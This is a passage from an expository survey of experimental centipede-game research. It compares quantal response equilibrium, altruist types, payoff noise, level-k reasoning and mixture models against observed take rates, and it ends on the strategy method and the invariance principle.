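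The limit QRE for these two games gives about the right spread of exit dates without any parameter fitted to the data, but it puts the most common exit too late. Raising β above its limit corrects the peak's position but makes the predictions much too concentrated. Forbidding the second mover to pass at the last node also improves the rest of the fit, although some subjects did pass there.

Compte's explanation for the discrepancy is that subjects exited too early for their own good, given how others played, and that more experience should lead them to wait longer. He also mentions risk aversion and regret as possible reasons for leaving early. For the six-move game, he compares a theory of where learning ends with the 29 first-round games, whose players had just begun. In the 1992 four-move sessions, however, subjects ended games slightly earlier as they gained experience. Nagel and Tang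 found no clear trend towards equilibrium over 100 rounds, which is at least consistent with a barrier to learning.

The barrier also depends on treating the game as one choice of an exit date. In an AQRE, the response at the last node doesn't depend on anyone else, so it settles after one round of adjustment. The response at the node before it depends only on the last node, so it settles after two. The whole four-move game settles after four rounds, whatever the value of β. Compte's procedure would then raise β without limit and arrive at the standard prediction that the first player takes at once. This would require players to keep learning about the later nodes even as play reached them less and less often.

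## Altruistic players and private payoffs as additions to noise

A model with noise alone predicts more taking at the first node and less passing at the last node than occurred in the 1992 data. Adding the altruistic players from McKelvey and Palfrey's original 1992 explanation is one way to reduce these errors.

### How a few altruists make selfish players pass

McKelvey and Palfrey assumed that each player has a small chance of being an altruist, someone who passes at every node. Everyone else wants only money, and nobody can tell the two types apart. Kawagoe and Takizawa put the resulting estimate at about 5 percent altruists, close to the 7 percent of subjects who always passed.

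The doubling payoffs make this equilibrium easy to work out for selfish players who never err. At node 4 of the four-move game, a selfish second mover takes. At node 3, a selfish first mover gains by passing only if the chance of facing an altruist is above one in seven.

If selfish second movers always took at node 2, the first mover would know that anyone who passed there was an altruist, and would pass at node 3. A selfish second mover would then do better to pass at node 2 and take the larger pot at node 4. If selfish second movers always passed at node 2, the first mover would learn nothing from a pass and would take at node 3, so a selfish second mover would do better to take at node 2.

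In equilibrium, selfish second movers therefore pass at node 2 just often enough to leave first movers indifferent at node 3. With 5 percent altruists, 35 percent of all second movers have to pass at node 2, so that altruists make up one seventh of those who pass. Selfish second movers therefore pass about 32 percent of the time. First movers take at node 3 with an overall probability of 6/7, which leaves selfish second movers indifferent at node 2. At node 1, every first mover passes, because the 35 percent chance of a pass at node 2 is well above one in seven.

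The take probabilities are then 0, .65, .86 and .86 at the nodes of the four-move game, and 0, 0, 0, .65, .86 and .86 in the six-move game. This resembles the observed pattern, in which players seldom take until near the end. In the four-move game, an altruist share of about 2 percent (1 in 49) is enough to make every selfish first mover pass at node 1.

Selfish players have two reasons to pass here. The opponent may be an altruist who will pass the pot back, and passing makes the player look more like an altruist, which can persuade a selfish opponent to pass too.

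Without errors, however, this model assigns zero probability to a take at node 1, and 20 of the four-move games ended that way. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added mistakes in both actions and beliefs. *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991) uses a similar model, in which players sometimes choose by tossing a coin, to study whether people also learn how common altruists are.

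Their 76 Caltech students played a three-move game twice, against different opponents. In one version of the model, players carried what they had learned from the first opponent into the second game, while in the other they started afresh. The researchers updated their confidence in the two versions as the data came in, and stopped the experiment after 19 groups of four because the evidence already favoured the version with learning.

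### Noise and altruists together

McKelvey and Palfrey added altruists to AQRE in 1998. In this model, selfish players respond noisily to payoffs, altruists always pass, and everyone knows the share of altruists. Their corrected results are below, alongside the observed take rates.

| | Four moves: observed | Four moves: noise and altruists | Six moves: observed | Six moves: noise and altruists |
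|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | .071 | .085 | .007 | .029 |
| Node 2 | .383 | .314 | .065 | .057 |
| Node 3 | .644 | .779 | .215 | .088 |
| Node 4 | .754 | .937 | .527 | .535 |
| Node 5 | – | – | .732 | .871 |
| Node 6 | – | – | .846 | .931 |
| Precision β (per dollar) | – | 3.31 | – | 1.33 |
| Selfish share *q* | – | .96 | – | .97 |
| Log-likelihood | −382.3 | −402.5 | −423.7 | −454.4 |

Here *q* is the share of selfish players, although El-Gamal and colleagues use the same letter for the share of altruists. The estimates therefore imply 4 percent altruists in the four-move game and 3 percent in the six-move game. The take probabilities are for both types combined. At node 4 of the four-move game, a selfish second mover takes 99.5 percent of the time, and altruists lower the overall rate to 93.7 percent.

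The share of altruists among second movers rises between nodes 2 and 4 because selfish players are more likely to drop out by taking. At the estimated β, a selfish second mover passes at node 2 with probability .673. Bayes' rule divides the probability of an altruist passing by the total probability of a pass:

.04 / (.04 + .96 × .673) ≈ .058.

A first mover at node 3 therefore believes there is a 5.8 percent chance of facing an altruist, up from 4 percent. In the model without errors, one pass at node 2 raised that belief from 5 percent to 14 percent. The increase is much smaller here because two thirds of selfish second movers also pass at node 2. Altruists contribute mostly by passing at the last node themselves, and imitating them adds little to a player's reputation.

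Those last-node passes also explain why the estimated precision roughly doubles when the model includes altruists, from 1.70 to 3.31 with four moves and from 0.61 to 1.33 with six. In plain AQRE, second movers pass at node 4 by mistake about 6 percent of the time, and a higher β would nearly eliminate these mistakes. When 4 percent of players are altruists, the pass rate at node 4 is also about 6 percent, even though selfish players almost never pass there, so the value of passing at node 3 is about $1.15 in both models.

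Selfish players can then be precise at node 1 and still have a reason to pass there. Passing is worth 66 cents more than taking in plain AQRE and 70 cents more with altruists. But the chance of taking depends on this gain multiplied by β, and that product rises from 1.1 to 2.3, so the take probability at node 1 falls from .246 to .085. Without altruists, a β of 3.31 would give take probabilities of .298, .659, .928 and .995 at the four nodes, all far too high.

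In the four-move game, the log-likelihood improves by 22 points over plain AQRE. It improves by 29 points at node 1, worsens by about 7 at node 3, and hardly changes at nodes 2 and 4. In the six-move game, it improves by 80 points, again because the predictions for the opening nodes are much better. The largest remaining error in that game is at node 3, where the model predicts about 23 takes and players took 56 times.

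Adding altruists to the model doesn't fix its predictions for the last node of the four-move game. If all 14 passes at node 4 came from altruists, about 15 percent of second movers would have to be altruists. First movers who knew this would mostly pass at node 3, but 64 percent of first movers there took. The estimated share of altruists stays low because a larger share would make the predictions at node 3 much worse.

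The model carries over to new conditions better than plain AQRE does, though not well. With quadrupled payoffs, the four-move estimates predict that about 2 percent of first movers take at node 1, while plain AQRE predicts 67 percent. The observed rate was 15 percent. Applied to the six-move game, the same estimates give a log-likelihood of about −604, compared with −904 for plain AQRE. That is 150 points worse than refitting the model to the six-move game, mainly because the model predicts almost no taking at the first three nodes. The share of altruists is similar in both games, but β has to fall by more than half to fit the longer game.

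### Noise in the payoffs

An altruist is an extreme case of a player whose preferences differ from the cash payoffs. Zauner's (1999) *A Payoff Uncertainty Explanation of Results in Experimental Centipede Games* allows for milder differences by adding a private random disturbance to each player's payoffs. Players know their own disturbances but not their opponent's, so a player who gives up money by passing may be choosing correctly given their own preferences.

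In AQRE, by contrast, new disturbances arise at each node and may be either errors or tastes. Goeree and colleagues note that Zauner also used normally distributed disturbances instead of the logit rule.

Zauner's model has a log-likelihood of −418.3 in the four-move game and −506.4 in the six-move game. These are better than plain AQRE by about 7 and 28 points, but worse than the model with altruists by about 16 and 52. It predicts take probabilities of .214 and .186 at the first node of the two games, which are still far too high. At the last node, its predictions are almost identical to those of plain AQRE.

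Normally distributed disturbances change every player's payoffs, but very large ones are rare. Passing at the last node costs a player a lot of money, so few players have a disturbance large enough to make them pass. Altruists pass whatever the cost, so a 3 percent share of them raises the predicted rate of passing at node 6 to about 7 percent, while Zauner's model predicts 2 percent.

Risk attitudes may also make players' preferences differ from the cash payoffs. Georgalos (2019) tested this in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games*, with 295 six-move games from several experiments. Only 3 percent of the games ended at node 1, whereas plain AQRE predicted 26 percent.

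Georgalos made two changes to AQRE. Players overweight unlikely outcomes, as in Blavatskyy's account of the centipede game, and each extra dollar is worth less to them as payoffs rise. For the second change he used the utility function

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* = 0 means indifference to risk and a higher *r* means more aversion to it. The estimate of *r* was 0.866. With the estimated probability weighting, a 6 percent chance counts as about 11 percent.

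Georgalos compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure based on likelihood that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Probability weighting alone gave 1126.5, and adding risk aversion lowered this to 1042.1. The model with both changes fitted better than AQRE with beliefs about altruists, but only slightly better than a model of limited reasoning, which scored 1045.1. It also performed best when Georgalos estimated the models on four of his five data sets and used them to predict the fifth.

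Strangely, risk aversion helps to explain passing, even though passing is the risky choice. A player with *r* = 0.866 who will move again if both players pass should pass only if the chance of the opponent taking next is below about .70, compared with .857 for a player who cares only about expected money.

Curved utility more likely improves the fit because it makes the stakes, measured in utility, grow more slowly during the game. With *r* = 0.866, doubling every payoff raises the difference in utility by only about 10 percent, so the logit rule no longer predicts nearly random play at the small early pots and nearly perfect play at the large late ones. Luce's rule has much the same effect without assuming risk aversion, so the estimate of *r* may be a poor measure of how cautious the players were.

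Adding altruists, using curved utility, giving the two roles separate precisions or changing the response rule can correct the poor prediction at node 1, so a better fit to the choices is weak evidence for any one of these changes. Experiments that change or measure the motive for passing are stronger tests.

### A game in which passing helps nobody

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey designed their 1996 experiment to remove the benefit of cooperation by fixing the pot at $3.20. Taking at node 1 splits the pot evenly. Each pass then shifts a quarter of the smaller share to the larger one, which the next player can take. At node 2, the second mover can take $2.00 and leave $1.20. The split is $2.30 to $0.90 at node 3 and about $2.82 to $0.38 by node 6.

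In the constant-sum game, backward induction predicts that a selfish player will take at once, which is also the fairest outcome. In the growing game, a player who passes and then sees the opponent take gives up $1 for every $3.50 the opponent gains. In the constant-sum game, the opponent gains only $1 for every $1 the player gives up. *An Experimental Study of Constant-sum Centipede Games* concluded that altruism could not explain passing in this game.

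The nine sessions, three of them at the University of Iowa, used games of six or ten moves. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that 27.6 percent of first-round pairs in the six-move game stopped at node 1 and 55.2 percent at node 2. In the ten-move game the figures were 37.3 and 17.0 percent. More than half of first movers in both games therefore turned down an even split.

Passing at the first node was sometimes the more profitable choice. In the first round of the ten-move game, only 10 of the 37 second movers who reached node 2 took. A first mover who passed and then took at node 3 would have earned about $2.00 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking at once. In the six-move game, 16 of 21 second movers took at node 2, and the same plan would have earned about $1.46.

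QRE beat the "always take" model with learning in eight of the nine sessions. Its advantage is that its players expect each other's mistakes, so a selfish player can deliberately pass, hoping the opponent will then pass by mistake.

Palfrey drew a broad conclusion in the magazine: "You don't have to hypothesize altruists or other extraneous factors." The experiment shows that people pass even when altruism gives them almost no reason to, so an explanation of the growing game based only on altruists would omit the effect of noise. But it can't show that altruists are absent when the pot grows. Someone might give up $1.60 so that another person gains $5.60, as a pass at node 4 of the 1992 game does, and still refuse to give up 40 cents so that the other person gains 40 cents. McKelvey and Palfrey's own later estimates improved considerably when they put altruists back into the growing game.

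*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) compared growing and constant pots more directly. Sixty students played each three-move version for 15 rounds, stating their choices and their beliefs about their opponents. Wang chose payoffs that made the break-even beliefs the same in both versions. In each, a first mover who wanted only money should pass if the chance of the second mover passing was above one third.

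Subjects maximised their own earnings, given their stated beliefs, more often when the pot was constant than when it grew, and they expected their opponents to do the same. Wang explains the difference with a model in which some players value a larger total for both players. Noise could also contribute, because a wrong choice can lose a player more money in one game than in the other even when the break-even beliefs are equal. Even with a growing pot, the rate of choices that fitted the subjects' beliefs was not significantly below 80 percent, so most play did not look like error.

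### Measuring preferences and beliefs

The models above infer preferences from the same choices they are meant to explain. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured preferences separately. He asked each subject to compare every possible outcome of a game with a lottery between a very good and a very bad outcome. An outcome's utility was the chance of the very good outcome at which the subject was indifferent between that outcome and the lottery. Subjects also stated what they expected their opponents to do, and what they thought their opponents preferred and expected of them. Healy paid subjects so that truthful answers earned them the most.

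In a centipede game with sharply rising payoffs, a sizeable fraction of subjects preferred letting the opponent take at the next node to taking the money themselves. Passing was the best action for these altruists whatever the opponent did. Selfish subjects knew that many opponents were altruists and passed at the early nodes because they correctly expected an altruist to pass back.

Healy also designed a game in which the pot grew by steady steps and the player who took it got practically everything. Fewer subjects had altruistic preferences in this game. Selfish subjects seemed to know this, and the vast majority of games ended at node 1.

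Healy's evidence for altruism is that the measured preferences changed along with the behaviour, and that selfish players' beliefs changed to match. The change in behaviour alone would not favour altruism over noise, because plain AQRE would also predict earlier taking in the second game, where a player who passes risks almost the whole pot for a modest increase. The evidence supports QRE's assumption that players correctly anticipate each other, but it contradicts its explanation of early passing as noise, because the passes that selfish players expected came from people who wanted to pass.

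Healy's account also differs from the 1992 one in that his selfish players pass to take advantage of altruists, without needing to convince anyone that they are altruists themselves. A pass was already weak evidence of altruism in the noisy model of 1998, where it raised the believed probability that the passer was an altruist only from 4 to 5.8 percent.

Asking people about their preferences and beliefs could change how they play. Healy ran further sessions without the questions and found no effect on behaviour in seven of the eight games he studied. His definition of selfishness applies only within a given game, so a subject who counts as selfish may still care about the opponent, but not enough to change how the subject ranks that game's outcomes.

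In some of Healy's other games, people did choose against their stated preferences and beliefs. For example, many who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma had reported preferences that made defecting the better action. But subjects who chose against their preferences in one game were no more likely than others to do so in another, which is further evidence against treating precision as a fixed personal trait.

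In *Social Centipedes*, Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013) found a result that is harder to explain by altruism. They divided subjects into groups before a one-shot centipede game. If people pass because they care about the other player, they should pass more with members of their own group, but the subjects kept passing longer with outsiders. Le Coq and colleagues explained this by players' beliefs, since stopping pays only for a player who is confident enough that the partner will stop at the next node. Preferences also explained little of the play in the sixteen games that Iriberri and colleagues studied. In many of those games, players had much less reason to be generous than in the 1992 game.

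## Accurate beliefs or limited reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium drops standard theory's assumption that players always choose the best action, but keeps the assumption that their beliefs about each other are correct on average. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, call the second assumption mutual consistency.

The 1992 data give some reason to doubt that players' beliefs are accurate, since most first movers who reached node 3 of the four-move game took, although passing there paid more on average.

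Level-k models drop the assumption that players' beliefs are correct but keep best response, meaning that each player chooses the best action given what they expect of others. Each player expects others to think less far ahead than they do themselves.

### Level-k in the four-move game

The level-k model starts from a level-0 player who chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Usually no actual player is at level 0, and level-1 players only believe that their opponents are.

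Kawagoe and Takizawa apply this to the centipede game by treating each player's behaviour as a plan. In the four-move game, the first mover can plan to take at node 1, take at node 3, or pass at both. The second mover can plan to take at node 2, take at node 4, or pass at both. A level-0 player picks each of their three plans with probability one third.

For a level-1 first mover, taking at node 1 is worth $0.40. Planning to take at node 3 yields $0.20 if the second mover takes at node 2 and $1.60 otherwise, an average of $1.13. Always passing is worth

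($0.20 + $0.80 + $6.40) / 3 ≈ $2.47,

so a level-1 first mover always passes. For a level-1 second mover, the three plans are worth $0.57, $1.23 and $0.70, and the best of them is to take at node 4.

A level-2 first mover expects a take at node 4, so takes at node 3. A level-2 second mover expects the first mover to keep passing, so still waits until node 4 to take. (Kawagoe and Takizawa's table has this player taking at node 2, but that would earn $0.80 instead of $3.20.) The same steps give the rest of the table.

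| Level | Four moves: first mover | Four moves: second mover | Six moves: first mover | Six moves: second mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always pass | Take at 4 | Always pass | Take at 6 |
| 2 | Take at 3 | Take at 4 | Take at 5 | Take at 6 |
| 3 | Take at 3 | Take at 2 | Take at 5 | Take at 4 |
| 4 | Take at 1 | Take at 2 | Take at 3 | Take at 4 |

Each player exits one turn earlier for every two additional levels of reasoning. A first mover takes at node 1 from level 4 upwards in the four-move game, but only from level 6 upwards in the six-move game. If few people reason that far, taking at node 1 should be uncommon in the four-move game and very rare in the six-move game. The observed rates were 7 percent and under 1 percent, whereas AQRE with a single precision parameter predicts at least 23 percent in both games.

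Level-k can also account for the takes at node 3. If 33 percent of players are at level 1, 29 percent at level 2, 31 percent at level 3 and 7 percent at level 4, the take probabilities at the first three nodes are .07, .38 and .65 even without noise, as in the experiment. We would expect three adjustable shares to match three rates, so the exact fit means little by itself. But AQRE can't match those rates at any β, and level-k gives a reason for the takes at node 3, since level-2 and level-3 first movers are certain that the second mover will take next.

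At node 4, however, the level-k model predicts that players of every level take, but 14 of the 57 second movers who got there passed. Like QRE, level-k needs errors or altruists to explain those passes.

Both theories predict that games will last well beyond node 1, but for different reasons. In a QRE, first movers pass early because they correctly expect second movers to pass often enough to make it worthwhile. A level-1 first mover passes because they mistakenly believe the second mover chooses at random. Kawagoe and Takizawa point out that a selfish first mover who expected an altruist would also always pass. Researchers can't tell from a single choice which of these beliefs produced it.

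### First-round play in seven data sets

Kawagoe and Takizawa compared how well the theories fit first-round play in seven games from earlier experiments. They assumed that players at each level choose among plans by the logit rule, given that level's beliefs. They estimated the precision together with the shares of levels 1 to 4. The table gives the log-likelihoods.

| Game | AQRE | AQRE with altruists | Level-k |
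|---|---|---|---|
| Growing pot, four moves | −48.2 | −43.3 | −37.7 |
| Growing pot, six moves | −57.7 | −53.0 | −47.2 |
| Growing pot, twelve moves | −120.8 | – | −109.9 |
| Constant pot, six moves | −38.5 | −37.8 | −35.9 |
| Constant pot, ten moves | −97.0 | −96.9 | −99.4 |
| Three players, high stakes | −51.3 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Three players, low stakes | −62.4 | −43.6 | −41.4 |

Level-k fits best in six of the seven games. Kawagoe and Takizawa checked the differences with Vuong's test, which compares two models when neither is a special case of the other. The test measures one model's average advantage per observation relative to how much that advantage varies. Level-k's lead over the better version of AQRE was statistically significant in five of the six games, but not in the three-player game with high stakes.

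Level-k fits worse than AQRE only in the ten-move game, and that result looks like a calculation error. The printed level-k prediction is that one game in ten runs to the end without a take, but the model as defined, with the printed shares and precision, predicts about one in a thousand. The corrected log-likelihood is about −92, better than either version of AQRE. A similar error overstates level-k's fit in the four-move game, but the model can still reach about −40 there, which is also better than AQRE.

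Level-k outperformed AQRE most clearly in their own experiment in Japan. It correctly predicts that more than half of the games with a growing pot end at node 5, because first movers at levels 2 and 3 both plan to take there. The log-likelihoods were −56.6 for level-k, −80.2 for AQRE with altruists and −91.9 for plain AQRE. With a constant pot, level-k and AQRE with altruists fit almost equally well.

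Some of this advantage comes from flexibility. Level-k has four free parameters (three shares and a precision), compared with two for AQRE with altruists and one for plain AQRE. The four-move game has only five possible endings, so four parameters can get very close to any set of frequencies. Under the Akaike criterion, each additional parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least one point to justify including it. Level-k easily passes that test in both growing games from 1992. In the three-player games it leads AQRE with altruists by only about two points, roughly the minimum needed to justify its two extra parameters.

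First-round data also favour level-k because players have had no chance to learn how others behave. If accurate beliefs come from experience, QRE should fit later rounds better. Kawagoe and Takizawa's result therefore describes how people approach an unfamiliar game, while the 1992 estimates of β use data from nine or ten games per person.

Researchers can also choose how level 0 behaves. Kawagoe and Takizawa tried three versions on their Japanese data: a player who picks a plan at random, one who tosses a coin at every node, and an altruist who always passes. With a growing pot, the choice makes almost no difference, because all three lead to the same best responses at levels 1 to 4. With a constant pot, the altruist fits much worse (−67.8) than the coin tosser (−57.5) or the random plan (−56.5). They chose the random plan, which fit at least as well as the alternatives in both games.

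A more serious problem is that the estimated levels change from game to game, much as β does. The share of level-1 players is 47 percent in the four-move game, 7 percent in the six-move game and 67 percent in the six-move game with a constant pot. In the twelve-move game, all subjects are at level 4. Estimates that vary this much across similar games do not reflect a fixed depth of reasoning.

Level-k also has trouble explaining the effect of stakes. Without noise, it predicts that multiplying every payoff by the same number has no effect, because the best response at each level stays the same. Kawagoe and Takizawa suggest that people may reason further when more money is at stake, but their estimates don't support this. In the three-player game, everyone is at level 2 when stakes are low. When stakes are high, 47.5 percent are at level 1 and 52.5 percent at level 3, so the average level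 barely changes.

### Levels that change with experience

Ho and Su's *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013) extends the idea to repeated play. Players choose from a hierarchy of rules, each a best response to the one below it. The top rule, with an infinite level, is backward induction. Players start with a guess about which rules their opponents follow, respond to it, and revise it after seeing how games end.

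Ho and Su designed the model to capture two regularities in centipede experiments. People reason back only so far from the end of the game, which is called limited induction, and they gradually take earlier as they repeat the game. In the model, a player whose opponents take earlier than expected moves up to a higher rule and then takes earlier too.

In the dynamic model, play always converges to backward induction with enough repetition, whereas an AQRE with a constant β predicts no trend. Play showed no clear trend over Nagel and Tang's 100 rounds, which fits the dynamic model poorly. Slow learning might explain this, since a player who takes first never finds out how much longer the opponent would have waited.

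### Sixteen games designed to separate the theories

The two games that most experimenters have used do little to distinguish QRE from level-k. Most of the rival theories predict exit in the middle or near the end of the 1992 game with a growing pot, and at the first or second opportunity in the constant-sum game. Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed their sixteen six-move games so that the theories' predictions would differ as often as possible. Across the 32 combinations of game and role, the most likely choice under QRE differs from the level-1 choice about two thirds of the time, and from the level-2 and level-3 choices a little over half the time.

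They recruited 151 subjects at the University of the Basque Country in 2015, 76 as first movers and 75 as second movers. For each game, a subject chose the first node at which to take, or chose never to take. Nobody learned any results until all sixteen games were over, so subjects couldn't adjust their play to what others had done. Each subject then received the earnings from three randomly selected games, at €0.10 per point.

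One of the games with a growing pot shows how the design works. Level-1 first movers should wait until node 5 to take, and level-1 second movers until node 4. QRE, at the β the researchers later estimated, predicts that 78 percent of first movers take at node 1 and 84 percent of second movers at node 2. Neither theory described everyone in the experiment. Only 16 percent of first movers chose node 1, while 58 percent chose node 3, as players at levels 2 and 3 should, and 18 percent chose node 5. Among second movers, 49 percent chose node 4 and 31 percent chose node 2.

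To divide the subjects between theories, Iriberri and colleagues used a mixture model. It assumes that each person follows one rule in all sixteen games, with some errors. Suppose rule *k* gives a plan probability *P*. A person following that rule chooses the plan with probability

(1 − ε)*P* + ε/4,

where ε is the chance of choosing at random among the four plans. QRE needs no ε because its errors are already part of the theory. Multiplying over the sixteen games gives the likelihood *L* of a person's choices under each rule, and the likelihood for that person in the whole model is

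*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *pₖLₖ*.

The shares *p* add up to 1, so one theory's share can rise only if others fall. The researchers tried a second version, in which people following the other rules make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

| Rule | Share with uniform errors | Share with payoff-sensitive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Take at the first opportunity (equilibrium) | 9% | 10% |
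| Level 1 | 29% | 41% |
| Level 2 | 18% | 8% |
| Level 3 | 10% | 6% |
| QRE | 28% | 29% |
| Optimist (aims for the largest possible payoff) | 3% | 3% |
| Altruist (maximises the total payoff) | 2% | 1% |
| Averse to unequal payoffs | 3% | 2% |

Level-k accounts for about 55 percent of subjects and QRE for just under 30 percent, however errors are modeled. The split between levels 1 and 2 is much less certain. Altruism and dislike of inequality explain very little here. When the researchers let the strength of these concerns vary, the two types together accounted for 14 percent of subjects, but their concerns were so weak that they chose almost like selfish equilibrium players.

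For most subjects, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to a single rule. Iriberri and colleagues (2020) conclude that QRE and level-k are both needed, because each explains the behavior of different people. The classification is fairly stable. When the researchers left out one game at a time and re-estimated the model, 42 percent of subjects kept the same rule in all sixteen estimates, and 77 percent did in at least twelve.

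The level-k players had wrong beliefs, and they also often failed to best respond to those beliefs. With uniform errors, ε is .59 for level 1, which means that these subjects chose the level-1 plan only about 56 percent of the time. Error rates are similar for levels 2 and 3.

The estimate of β for the QRE group is 0.38 per point, or 3.8 per euro, compared with 0.61 per dollar for the 1992 six-move game. This experiment's copy of that game also has nominal payoffs ten times as large, starting at 40 points, or €4, for the first mover. At the estimated precision, QRE predicts that 76 percent of second movers in this version plan to take at node 2 and that 86 percent of first movers plan to take at node 3. The QRE group is much more precise than the average 1992 subject, presumably because the model attributes most of the late passing to level-k players.

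The version of QRE in the mixture treats each plan as a single choice. Iriberri and colleagues also tried AQRE, which models a separate noisy choice at each node, and found it fitted less well. Their subjects chose whole plans, so this result is not a direct test of AQRE in games that people play move by move.

### Predicting a game left out of the estimates

Good predictions for new games are better evidence than a close fit, particularly for a model with this many parameters. Iriberri and colleagues estimated the mixture on fifteen games and used it to predict choices in the sixteenth, repeating this for every game. Random guessing would predict one choice in four correctly. The mixture did almost 90 percent better, predicting nearly half correctly, and a model with only levels 1 to 3 did a little less than 80 percent better than guessing.

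They also compared the probability each model assigned to the whole group's choices. The mixture beat random guessing in all sixteen games, improving log-likelihood by 12 percent on average. Level-k alone improved it by 9 percent on average but did worse than random guessing in two games. QRE alone averaged −2 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

QRE alone predicted better than the mixture in five of the sixteen games and equally well in three more. Its average is so low because of a few very bad predictions, especially in two of the games with a growing pot. In one of those, the 1992 game, its log-likelihood was 60 percent worse than that of random guessing. The difference in stakes is a likely reason. The 1992 game has prizes of up to 2,560 points, and a β that works in games with small prizes makes QRE's predicted probabilities far too extreme when the prizes are that large.

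So the same β can apply to many centipede games, provided that their payoffs are of similar size. When the researchers added a second QRE group with its own β, the two QRE groups had shares of 22 and 6 percent, and the shares of the other rules hardly changed.

Iriberri and colleagues also checked whether their list of rules was incomplete. They treated each subject's sixteen choices as a new rule and tested whether it described many other people. Eight of these rules described at least a tenth of the subjects in the same role and differed enough from the existing rules. All eight subjects behind them switched between neighbouring levels from game to game, either levels 1 and 2 or levels 2 and 3. This again suggests that a person's depth of reasoning is not constant.

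### Noise and limited reasoning in the same person

If people both make errors and misjudge others, a model could combine the two instead of assigning them to different groups. Evans and Prokopenko do this with what they call the quantal hierarchy model. A player has a precision β for the choice at hand and assumes that precision falls by a constant factor γ, between 0 and 1, with every further step:

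β, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

When γ = 1, the player expects all later choices to be as precise as the current one, and the model becomes AQRE. When γ is below 1, the player expects more errors in choices further ahead, including their own.

Evans and Prokopenko fitted this model to the 1992 data, repeatedly estimating it on half of the observations and predicting the other half. For the four-move game, the estimates were β = 12.43 and γ = .22. The player at node 1 would therefore assign a precision of about 2.7 to the choice at node 2, 0.6 at node 3 and 0.1 at node 4. This player chooses carefully but expects the choice at node 4 to be nearly random.

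The quantal hierarchy model's prediction error was 23 percent lower than QRE's in the four-move game and 69 percent lower in the six-move game. The comparison also included the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players best respond to a mixture of all lower levels instead of only the next one down. It predicted about as well as QRE with four moves and much better with six, though not as well as the quantal hierarchy model. Both results suggest that relaxing the assumption of correct beliefs helps most in the longer game, where AQRE's predictions for the opening nodes are furthest from the data.

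Plain level-k came fourth of the five models, ahead only of Nash equilibrium. This result doesn't contradict Kawagoe and Takizawa, because Evans and Prokopenko put everyone at the same level and allowed no errors. The best single level was usually 0, which means random play. A mixture of levels with noise is much more flexible, and most of level-k's success in the centipede game depends on that flexibility.

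Splitting the data from one game guards against overfitting but doesn't show whether the parameters carry over to another game. For the six-move game, the quantal hierarchy estimates change to β = 19.1 and γ = .14. The model also can't establish that players are wrong about others, because it leaves out altruists at the last node, who raise the value of passing early just as a low γ does.

Other theories assume that people look only a limited number of moves ahead. In Marco Mantovani's model, players consider a certain number of nodes and treat the game as if it ended there. Passing can then be the best choice until the real end is within that range. Iriberri and colleagues added players who look two, three or four nodes ahead to their mixture. Those looking two or three ahead behaved much like levels 1 and 2, and the estimates did not support them once the mixture also included the levels.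 Those looking four ahead were almost indistinguishable from equilibrium players.

In Philippe Jehiel's model, players lump an opponent's decisions together, so they are right about the opponent's average behaviour but wrong about particular nodes. Second movers in the 1992 four-move game took in 45 percent of their decisions. A first mover at node 3 who applied that average to node 4 would value passing at $3.88 and should clearly prefer it to taking $1.60. Most took, so this mistake doesn't explain the choices at node 3. First movers would instead have had to overestimate how often second movers take at node 4.

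*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) studied whether people adjust to an opponent's likely mistakes in a game where generosity can play no part. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last one loses. The second mover can always force a win, but winning as first mover paid 500 units, compared with 200 for winning as second mover and 50 for losing. A player who cares only about expected money should therefore ask to go first if the opponent has more than a one in three chance of making a mistake.

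Subjects who had practised the game were significantly more likely to take this gamble when they knew that their opponent was a beginner, and tended to choose the safe position against experienced opponents. Beginners did not change their choices according to whom they faced. Passing early in the centipede game is a similar gamble, because the player gives up a certain gain in the hope that the opponent won't make the best reply.

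Rampal found that a model with limited foresight, in which players are also unsure how far ahead their opponent can see, fitted these data better than AQRE or Ho and Su's dynamic level-k. Dynamic level-k did badly because its players never overlook a strategy that guarantees a win, whereas real beginners often do. The ranking may not hold for the centipede game, which has no such strategy.

In another version of the experiment, nobody told the experienced subjects whom they were facing. They first watched the opponent play against a computer and were more likely to gamble if the opponent lost. Their guesses about the opponent's experience became more accurate as they saw more moves. Subjects in the 1992 experiment had much less information about their opponents, since they met a new one in every game and most games ended within a few moves.

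## Why the way the game is presented changes the prediction

McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects played the centipede game move by move. Nagel and Tang, and Iriberri and colleagues, had theirs choose a stopping point before the game began. Comparing these experiments makes sense only if people would make the same choices in both formats. Standard game theory implies that they would, but quantal response equilibrium implies that the format changes their choices.

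### The invariance principle

A sequential game can be written as a table that gives the payoffs for every pair of plans the players could follow, with plans that always lead to the same outcome merged into one. Under the invariance principle, people should play two games alike if both reduce to the same table. A player who knows what they would do at every node should lose nothing by saying so in advance.

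Nash equilibrium outcomes depend only on this table. According to Hu and colleagues, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that the same should be true of other solution concepts, but observed that it isn't true of many refinements of Nash equilibrium, including sequential equilibrium. In the centipede game, this doesn't affect the prediction, because every refinement predicts a take at node 1.

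Experimenters have a practical reason to rely on the principle. When subjects move in turn (the direct response method), experimenters don't learn what most of them would have done later in the game. Reinhard Selten's 1967 strategy method collects this information by having subjects state their choices in advance.

The strategy method comes in two forms. Under the full strategy method, each player in a six-move game chooses to take or pass at all three of their nodes, which makes eight possible plans. Someone who takes at the first node still has to choose at the other two. Under the reduced strategy method, a player chooses only the node at which they will first take, or chooses never to take, which leaves four plans.

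### Fewer options for a random player

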